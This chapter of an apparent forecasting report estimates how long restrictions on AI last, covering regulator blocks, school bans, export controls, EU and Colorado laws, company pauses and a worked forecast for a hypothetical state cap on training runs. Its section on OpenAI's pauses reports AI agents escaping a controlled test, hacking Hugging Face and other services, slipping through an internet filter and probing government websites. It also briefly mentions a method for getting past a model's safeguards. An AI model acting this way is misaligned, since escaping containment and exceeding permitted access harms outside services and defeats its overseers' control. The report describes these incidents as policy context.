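On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT, which it suspected of breaking European privacy law. OpenAI cut off Italian users, and the Garante gave it until 30 April to meet a list of demands (The Hacker News, 2023). OpenAI's changes included a form that let people keep their data out of its training. Service returned on 28 April, after 28 days (Fortune, 2023), but the case stayed open. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that a European task force would continue the review. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million.

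The same regulator issued an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on 30 January 2025 and does not appear to have withdrawn it. The two companies behind DeepSeek had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which the Garante (2025) called "entirely unsatisfactory". D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, treats the order as final, while the privacy blog datenschutz notizen wrote that it applies until the regulator has finished investigating. The order has no fixed end date under either reading. The app left Italian app stores, although people who already had it could reportedly go on using it.

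DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's privacy regulator that it had not properly considered Korean law, and it suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after the company revised its privacy policy. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries restored access after xAI promised safeguards, Malaysia after 12 days and Indonesia after 22.

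In each of these cases, a regulator found a fault in one company's product and blocked the product to get the fault fixed. A company that accepted the regulator's authority was back within weeks. DeepSeek denied that authority in Italy and is still under the order there. The comparison is fairly clean because both Italian cases involved the same regulator and law, but there are only two of them.

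### School bans and their return

New York City's public schools, the largest district in the United States, restricted ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. The district was originally concerned about safety and accuracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). The restriction was milder than most headlines suggested, because any school could request access. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, explained this in Chalkbeat and said ChatGPT had been added to a list of restricted websites that included YouTube and Netflix. Banks ended the restriction on 18 May, after four and a half months.

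When New York announced a laboratory to work out its AI policy, Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that other districts had copied its ban. Not all of them lifted their bans when New York did. Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025) reported that many districts still kept ChatGPT off school devices in the fourth school year after its release. New York's example doesn't prove that AI bans end quickly, because it is chosen for having ended, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the other bans did.

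In early September 2026, New York banned AI again, blocking it for roughly 600,000 students from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade and limiting high school students to specific uses. Hours later, Los Angeles, the second-largest district, stopped all its students from using AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Meanwhile, candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

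New York's second ban came three years and three months after the city lifted the first, close to the intervals for cannabis in Thailand and drug possession in Oregon. The first ban covered one website for everybody, while the second covers generative AI in general for younger children. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, traces the new policies in both cities to parents' worries about classroom technology. In 2023 the complaints came mostly from educators.

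The EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access* describes New York's new policy as a one-year moratorium, so both cities' bans have a planned end. Unless officials renew them, they will expire, a seventh way for a ban to end, which did not happen in any of the five histories.

A ban's scope may also shrink without any announcement. Google's search engine now summarises results with generative AI by default, and the Los Angeles school district could only direct students not to interact with the summaries. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that districts banning AI probably mean chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems. He expects a series of odd cases in which teachers ask whether some other product counts. Each exception would loosen the ban a little, and most would be hard to date.

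### Police use of facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using it. Critics objected that the software made more mistakes on women and people with darker skin, and that it could track anyone in public.

Other places followed quickly. From 2019 to 2021, at least eighteen cities and counties adopted bans that covered the police. Seven were in Massachusetts or Maine: Somerville, Northampton, Brookline, Cambridge, Boston, Portland, Maine, which had a two-stage ban, and Easthampton, which campaigners often add to the list.

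The other eleven were San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Santa Cruz in California, Portland in Oregon, King County and Bellingham in Washington State, and Minneapolis, Madison, New Orleans and Jackson. City or county councils passed all of them except Bellingham's, which voters approved in November 2021. Three states also restricted police use. Vermont banned it in 2020, Virginia in 2021 barred local police from using the software without the legislature's approval, and California kept the software out of police body cameras for three years from January 2020.

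Of the 21 restrictions, four have ended or loosened:

| Place | Began | Changed | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | October 2020 | Spring 2021 | About 7 months | New statute allowed use in child sexual exploitation cases |
| Virginia | July 2021 | July 2022 | 1 year | New statute allowed listed uses and set an accuracy standard |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | July 2022 | 1 year 7 months | Council allowed use in violent crime cases |
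| California, body cameras | January 2020 | January 2023 | 3 years | Moratorium expired |

Only one of the eighteen local bans is in the table. The eighteen have been in force for a combined 113 years or so, which gives a rate of 0.9 percent a year under the formula from the first chapter. Including the three states raises the rate to 3.4 percent. New Orleans and Virginia both relaxed their bans while violent crime was high and police chiefs were asking for the software, but kept some limits on its use.

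Police have also found ways around the bans. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked other agencies to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, which the city's loosened rules did not allow. The bans therefore overstate how far these cities have given up the technology, much as the federal ban on cannabis overstated how restricted the drug was in Colorado after 2012.

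### Export controls on chips and models

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later after the chip designer Nvidia had built weaker versions to fit under the limits. Nvidia then designed another weaker chip, the H20. On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, and the department began granting licences that August in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

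The 2022 rules had barred Nvidia from selling the more powerful H200 to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, this time with the government taking a 25 percent share, and a January 2026 rule put the change into effect. The rule required testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. It left Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Rubin, under the old restrictions.

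Chinese officials then discouraged or held up purchases of the H20 and the H200 because they wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Both governments must allow a cross-border sale, so the date Washington lifted its restriction is earlier than the date Chinese customers could buy freely. None of the five histories had this problem.

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule let eighteen allies buy American AI chips nearly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and banned sales to China and other adversaries. It also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

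On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. It understood the government to be concerned about a method of getting past Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known.

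The government allowed some access to Mythos 5 after about two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June, and withdrew the order entirely on 30 June. In the withdrawal letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the government based its decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic said Fable would be available worldwide the next day. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so companies can face restrictions without an order.

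### Laws in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its prohibitions came first, on 2 February 2025. The banned practices include social scoring, building face databases by scraping the internet, and using software to infer the emotions of workers or pupils. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. Duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed on schedule that August. Both sets of rules remain in force, though many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce them.

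The EU has postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The duties require companies to assess the systems' risks, document them and keep a person in charge. They were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and industry groups pressed for more time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the main duties back sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for regulated products back a year, to August 2028. The same negotiations added a prohibition on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

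Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but, unusually, publicly asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A bill to revise it failed in spring 2025, so that August the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law, and the federal Justice Department joined the case. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower version, due to take effect in January 2027, that drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people when an automated system has affected a decision about them.

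The original Colorado law, the European high-risk duties and the diffusion rule have never applied to anyone. Opponents had until the start date to press for changes, and legislators could postpone the rules without removing a protection anyone had begun to use. Long lead times seem to make delay more likely. The European prohibitions were due to start six months after the act became law and the general-purpose duties after a year, and both started on time. The high-risk duties and Colorado's law had lead times of twenty months or more, and both were delayed. But the rules with the longest lead times were also the most expensive to follow, which would explain the delays equally well. The diffusion rule had a lead time of only four months, but a new president took office in that time.

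### OpenAI's pauses and older company pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research, then allowed these uses again one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

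The post gave no start or end date for the two weeks. The Associated Press places the halt in July (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), although many accounts date it to the August announcement. The two-week figure understates the restriction, because on 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and much of the work on its Astra model was waiting for stricter security. The company had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability.

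The second pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The pause became public on Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites.

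Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's training pause as 11 days, counted from the incident to the resumption of training on 1 October. The wider pause lasted six days from its public announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders thought the pause might still be in force.

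OpenAI replaced both pauses with conditions. After the first, it required monitoring that it estimated used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. After the second, it barred live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider system of containment and review. The company imposed these restrictions itself and decided when it had satisfied them. It told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again.

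Some older company restrictions lasted much longer. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025, six years and eight months later. In June 2020, Amazon said it would stop selling its facial recognition software to police for a year. In 2021 it extended the halt indefinitely, and the halt still appears to be in place. These policies about customers cost the companies some sales, whereas a training pause held up OpenAI's main product.

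### Data centres

Towns and counties have restricted AI indirectly by limiting data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution far more than about AI itself. The count of 41 combines quite different restrictions on construction, from zoning changes to size limits.

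These measures are a month old, so they provide almost no evidence of how long such limits last. Older moratoriums on data centres are more informative. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres in July 2019 and started again a year later, with limits on their growth and location. Singapore also stopped in 2019 and resumed in January 2022 with strict efficiency rules. In both places, officials were worried about the electricity supply and wrote the new conditions during the pause, and neither case involved a vote or a lawsuit.

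Statewide limits have been harder to enact. In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in any state to approve a temporary halt on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

### How long the restrictions lasted

Thirteen of the restrictions came from national agencies or school systems:

| Restriction | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's block on Grok | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 days |
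| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days |
| Indonesia's block on Grok | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 days |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 days |
| South Korea's halt on DeepSeek downloads | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 72 days |
| US diffusion rule | 15 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 118 days, never took effect |
| US licence requirement for the H20 chip | 9 April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
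| New York schools' restriction on ChatGPT | January 2023 | 18 May 2023 | 4½ months |
| US ban on H200-class chips for China | October 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
| New York schools' AI moratorium | September 2026 | In force | 3 months so far |
| Los Angeles schools' AI moratorium | September 2026 | In force | 3 months so far |
| Italy's order against DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | In force | 1 year 10 months so far |
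| US ban on Nvidia's newest chips for China | October 2022 | In force | 4 years 2 months so far |

Among the nine restrictions that ended, the median length is 72 days. The Kaplan–Meier method, which also uses the four censored cases, gives a median of about four months. Dropping the diffusion rule, which never took effect, does not change that figure. The two chip bans come from the same 2022 rules, so they are not really separate cases.

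The next table groups restrictions by who imposed them. It includes every restriction with a known start date except the Amsterdam and Singapore moratoriums, which predate the AI boom.

| Imposed by | Restrictions | Lifted, loosened or lapsed after taking effect | Changed before taking effect | Still in force (censored) | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies and school systems | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 | About 4 months |
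| Legislatures and local councils | 24 | 4 | 2 | 18 | Not reached |
| Voters, on facial recognition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not reached |
| Voters, on data centres | About 40 | 0 | 0 | About 40 | Not reached after 1 month |
| Companies | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Too few to say |

The legislative row consists of twenty facial recognition bans, three parts of the EU's AI Act and Colorado's law. Fewer than a fifth of the restrictions that took effect have ended, so the median duration is longer than the period on record. The company row includes two pauses of two weeks or less and two policies that each lasted more than six years, so a median would not represent either group.

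Agencies' restrictions ended far sooner than legislatures' did, but they also restricted different things. Most agency actions stopped one company from selling a product that millions of people already used, and that company could immediately change the product or lobby the agency. City councils' facial recognition bans limit the city's own employees, so the companies that sell the software lose a few small customers and have little reason to pay for a repeal campaign in Somerville or Santa Cruz. An agency's ban on a technology that nobody was waiting to use might last as long as a council's.

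The routes also differ from those in the older cases. Agencies reversed themselves nine times, legislatures or councils changed the rules five times, companies ended their own restrictions three times, and one moratorium expired. No court struck down any of these restrictions, whereas courts lifted four of the nine older national barriers. Even Kalshi's eleven-month lawsuit took nearly three times as long as the typical agency restriction on AI lasted. A company that can get a block lifted in weeks by accepting conditions has little reason to sue. The lawsuit over Colorado's law may have hurried the legislature, which replaced the law before any judge ruled on its validity.

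The record is also biased toward restrictions that reporters noticed. They cover short blocks on famous products and sudden reversals, but not a school district that has quietly blocked ChatGPT since 2023. This bias affects the facial recognition bans least, because campaigners listed each one as it passed.

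## Using these base rates to forecast AI restrictions

Most of the long-lasting AI restrictions in this record are city bans on police software. A forecast for a stricter AI law therefore has to rely on the five histories of older prohibitions, which are useful only if AI restrictions resemble bans on gambling, drugs and financial products.

### How AI differs from gambling, drugs and finance

The table adds two restrictions on risky technology. One covered exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The other covered gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it.

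| | Gambling, cannabis, finance | Encryption exports | Gain-of-function research | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the ban protects | Mainly users and their families | Intelligence agencies and police | The public | The public |
| Who profits from the activity | Sellers and state treasuries | Software companies | Few people directly | A few very large companies |
| Ease of enforcement | Low | Low once the internet spread | High in federally funded laboratories | High in one state, but training can move |
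| Rivalry between countries | Slight | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Effect of a disaster | No single event | No new controls after September 2001 | Laboratory accidents led to a pause | Unknown |

AI restrictions most resemble past bans in who would profit from lifting them. AI companies, like bookmakers, lose money directly under a ban and have the money to campaign against it. Campaigners for betting and cannabis could also argue that adults should be free to take their own risks. That argument is weak for a dangerous AI model, which could hurt people who never used it, so AI restrictions will probably last longer.

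A large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips, which is much harder to hide than a cannabis plant or an offshore betting site, so a limit on training is less likely to end through quiet tolerance of violations. This applies less to the finished model, which is a file that anyone can copy.

Rivalry between countries makes limits on domestic developers harder to defend when foreign rivals face none, but it increases support for limits on a rival's access, such as the American ban on selling advanced chips to China.

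### Encryption exports, 1992 to 2000

After the Second World War, the United States classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) judge in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. In 1950 it cost American companies little, because they had few foreign customers. By the 1990s a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making separate domestic and export versions was expensive, so the export limits also kept strong encryption out of products sold at home.

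The government set its limits by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to crack than a 40-bit one.

| Date | What exporters could sell |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved products with keys of up to 40 bits, under a faster procedure |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop a way of recovering keys |
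| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to most private customers, after one review |
| October 2000 | Simpler rules for 23 countries, including for sales to their governments |

The limits on key length kept falling behind what customers wanted. In 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. By 1998 buyers around the world expected 128-bit keys, and foreign companies were ready to supply them. Programmers also shared encryption code freely online, and that code had no manufacturer for the government to license.

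The government loosened the controls through an agency decision made under the threat of a statute. Neither Congress nor the courts formally ended them. A bill to loosen them had gone through five House committees by 1999, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that two had rewritten it to be much more restrictive. Courts split over whether computer code counts as protected speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish his own code, but withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Diffie and Landau write that the administration gave way before the House could vote and so kept its power over exports.

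After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. There was no evidence that the attackers had relied on encryption, and neither the administration nor other members of Congress joined him. He dropped the idea within weeks.

Encryption is a good guide to restrictions on releasing or exporting trained models, since both concern files that are easy to send across borders. It is a weaker guide to limits on training, which takes place in large buildings. The trouble with key lengths could recur with any AI law that sets a numerical limit. Laws on the largest AI models generally base that limit on the amount of computation used in training, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation.

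### Gain-of-function research, paused twice

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, traces this first pause to safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories. *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), issued by the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months.

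A health department review replaced the pause. According to Reason magazine (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy in 2024, which the Trump administration suspended before it took effect.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt, more than seven years after the first had ended. An NIH notice passed on by the University of Maine ended support for such work in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended the rest. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, then prohibited federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous. It allows borderline projects only after an independent board has reviewed them. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*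 (2026), projects the agency has already flagged stay on hold until it has written its own rules. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the professional society for microbiologists objects that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

Both halts worked by withholding grants, so neither needed a vote in Congress. The U.S. Government policy acknowledges that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take a statute. It also exempts work done purely on computers. Most large AI developers are privately funded, so the government has no equivalent way to halt their work without Congress. What happened after the accidents is more useful for forecasting AI restrictions. One set of accidents led to a pause within months, then a lenient review system, and later a stricter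 ban. A forecaster who had counted the activity as permanently reopened in 2017 would have been wrong by 2025.

### Whether AI has a usable reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using base rates to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, because no past event is similar enough to serve as a reference class. They say that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. Without past cases or a tested theory, a probability is a guess, and guesses vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong record in forecasting.

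They accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who observed that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

The natural reply is that forecasting how long a law will last is a far more ordinary problem than forecasting the chance of extinction. Legislatures often amend and repeal laws, researchers have tracked thousands of them, and a forecast for 2031 can be checked in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor's position allows for such forecasts, since they think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful.

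The reply is only partly right. If estimates of ordinary quantities were consistent, different reference classes would produce similar rates, but the three rates in the forecast below range from 0.5 to 25 percent a year, a fiftyfold spread. By comparison, the two tournament medians differ by a factor of eight.

The reply is much stronger on whether anyone can learn which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another, the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome).

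Now suppose that 45 percent of state AI laws weaken within five years, and that one forecaster says 45 percent for each law while another says 20. The expected gap between their Brier scores is (0.45 − 0.20)² = 0.0625 per law, and its standard deviation is about 0.25. The number of laws that gives the better forecaster a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead is

N ≈ (1.645 × 0.25 / 0.0625)² ≈ 43

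States pass dozens of AI laws a year, so a forecaster could build such a record fairly quickly. In practice it would take more than 43, because one act of Congress or Supreme Court ruling could undo many laws at once.

The objection is partly right, because forecasting from a base rate means assuming that the process behind the past cases will continue. By 2031, AI could have changed the economy or caused a disaster on a scale that no legislature has faced. The forecast below is therefore conditional on politics working roughly as it does now.

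### Matching restrictions to past cases

| Type of AI restriction | Closest past cases | Their record | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency order against a product | Agency orders on AI since 2023 | Median of about four months | Orders that nobody fights may last far longer |
| Export control on models | Encryption controls | About fifty years, the last eight in retreat | A single case |
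| State statute | Laws that bind AI companies | About 25 percent a year weakened or delayed | Only two changes |
| Ballot measure | Close state referendums since 1900 | About 0.25 percent a year reversed | Few had rich opponents |
| Federal statute | Congress's bans on kinds of futures and options | 1.3 percent a year lifted | Only two endings |
| Treaty | COCOM, the Cold War export committee | 1949 to 1994 | A single case, and an informal one |
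| Company pause | OpenAI's two pauses | Two weeks or less | Google's pledge on weapons lasted over six years |

Through COCOM, the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports of sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc. It ended after the bloc collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members and looser rules, and lets each country decide its own exports. A treaty limiting AI would probably need to include China as well as the United States and its allies, so its prospects may be worse than COCOM's record suggests.

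The rate for state statutes comes from four items in the AI record: the three parts of the EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 law, each counted from the day it became law. The European high-risk duties and the Colorado law were each postponed or replaced within about two years. That makes two changes in nearly eight years across the four items, or 25 percent a year.

### A state limit on training runs, 2027 to 2031

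Suppose a state forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) at a data centre within its borders, unless a regulator has approved a safety plan. The governor signs the law on 1 July 2027, and it takes effect six months later. The question is whether any of the following happens by 31 December 2031, four and a half years after signing, even if someone later reverses it:

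- The legislature repeals the limit.
- A court blocks its enforcement for at least six months.
- A federal statute preempts it.
- The state raises the threshold at least tenfold, drops the approval requirement or postpones the start by a year or more.

The last item needs this much detail because "weakened" is otherwise the kind of vague outcome that Narayanan and Kapoor warn forecasters to avoid.

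The nearest existing law is New York's RAISE Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, it covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. California passed a similar law in 2025 and Illinois in 2026. All three laws rely on disclosure, and none caps training. Illinois will add outside audits from 2028.

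The forecast uses three yearly rates. The first, for repeal of laws in general, is set at 0.5 percent, which is within the rough range estimated for major federal laws and above the rate for state referendums. The second is 4.5 percent, from the five histories, counted from the federal bans. The third is 25 percent, from the laws that bind AI companies. The formula from the first chapter converts each rate into a probability over 4.5 years.

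| Starting point | Yearly rate | Chance by end of 2031 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General repeal | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |
| Five histories | 4.5% | 18% | 40% |
| Laws binding AI companies | 25% | 68% | 40% |

The general repeal rate gets the least weight because it counts only complete repeals, mostly of laws that had no rich opponent. The five histories include rich opponents. Their rate is pushed up because the cases were chosen by their outcome, and pushed down because only full openings count. The AI laws match the question best, but they include only two events.

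P = 0.2 × 2% + 0.4 × 18% + 0.4 × 68% ≈ 35%

The weights apply to the chances, not the yearly rates, because the forecaster is unsure which rate is correct. Averaging the rates first would give about 41 percent.

The next step is to adjust for how this law differs from the cases behind the rates. Each adjustment multiplies the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 35 percent is odds of about 0.54. Wealthy opponents need no adjustment, because the cases behind the rates already include them, namely the betting companies and the AI companies.

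| Feature of the hypothetical law | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| The federal government is trying to stop state AI laws | × 1.5 |
| It caps training, while existing state laws require disclosure | × 1.5 |
| Companies can train in another state instead of fighting | × 0.7 |
| The legislature acted despite federal threats, and voters have opposed data centres | × 0.8 |

Together these factors multiply the odds by 1.26, which raises the forecast to 40 percent. The factors are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose ones that leave the forecast unchanged.

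An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) adds that the administration directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the executive order, which can only tell federal officials what to do. But a lawsuit can still scare legislators into changing a law, as Colorado's rewrite of its own law suggests.

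The campaign may also have changed which laws states pass. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The order directs the federal government to leave alone state rules on child safety and on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A state could present a cap on training as a rule about data centres, though the Justice Department would surely dispute that description.

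Congress could preempt the law outright. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version of a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, now called the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A cap on training arguably falls outside all three areas. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would let state laws stricter than the federal one survive. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop an earlier plan to freeze state AI laws, so a sweeping preemption bill would have a hard time passing.

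The 40 percent could divide by route roughly as follows:

| First event | Chance |
|---|---|
| The state weakens or postpones the limit | 20% |
| A court blocks it | 9% |
| Congress preempts it | 7% |
| The state repeals it | 4% |
| None by the end of 2031 | 60% |

Weakening by the state gets the largest share because the body that passed the law made both changes in the AI record. Sponsors also tend to make concessions early. Before the RAISE Act was signed, New York's governor and legislature cut its fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Courts get a smaller share because they have struck down none of the AI restrictions so far, though a challenger could argue that a cap on training burdens interstate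 commerce or conflicts with federal policy.

### How the weights change the answer

| Weight on general repeal | On the five histories | On AI laws | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 29% | 34% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 51% | 57% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 68% | 72% |

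Giving each class substantial weight produces an estimate between about 20 and 60 percent. The estimate depends most on the weight given to the AI laws, whose rate is also the least certain. With two events in eight years, its exact 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 92 percent a year.

The choice of which restrictions to count within that class changes the forecast as much as the weights do. Counting all 24 restrictions that legislatures and councils have passed, including the city bans on facial recognition, gives six changes in about 125 combined years, or 4.8 percent a year. Under the main weights, this lowers the adjusted forecast from 40 to 19 percent. The narrower class seems better because a city that restricts its own police does not face opposition from an industry. A forecaster who suspects that Colorado's law and the European high-risk duties were unusually expensive should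 choose a forecast between the two figures.

### Evidence that should move the forecast

AI restrictions with long lead times before taking effect have tended to be delayed. If the state gave companies two years to prepare, the odds should rise by perhaps half, which would put the forecast at 50 percent.

*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobby group Engine, reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law after opposing similar efforts. If a company bound by a training cap endorsed it, that would be strong evidence that the cap will last. A lawsuit filed before the start date would be evidence against this. A loss for the state in the first court should change the forecast more than a win, because a single six-month injunction settles the question.

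If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, most of the seven points for preemption would disappear. A broad preemption clause would instead make the event nearly certain. A new president will also take office within the window, in January 2029, and could shut down the task force or expand it.

If developers could match the best models with training runs below 10²⁷ operations, the cap would matter less and companies would have less reason to oppose it. If foreign developers instead pulled ahead with runs far above the cap, the state would face the same pressure that gradually weakened the encryption controls.

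If investigators traced an accident to a large training run, the odds of lifting a restriction on such runs should fall sharply, perhaps by more than half, for the next two or three years. The laboratory breaches of 2014 had that effect on gain-of-function research. A disaster without a clear link to the restricted activity should lower the odds much less. Senator Gregg called for limits on encryption after the September 11 attacks, but Congress did not adopt them.

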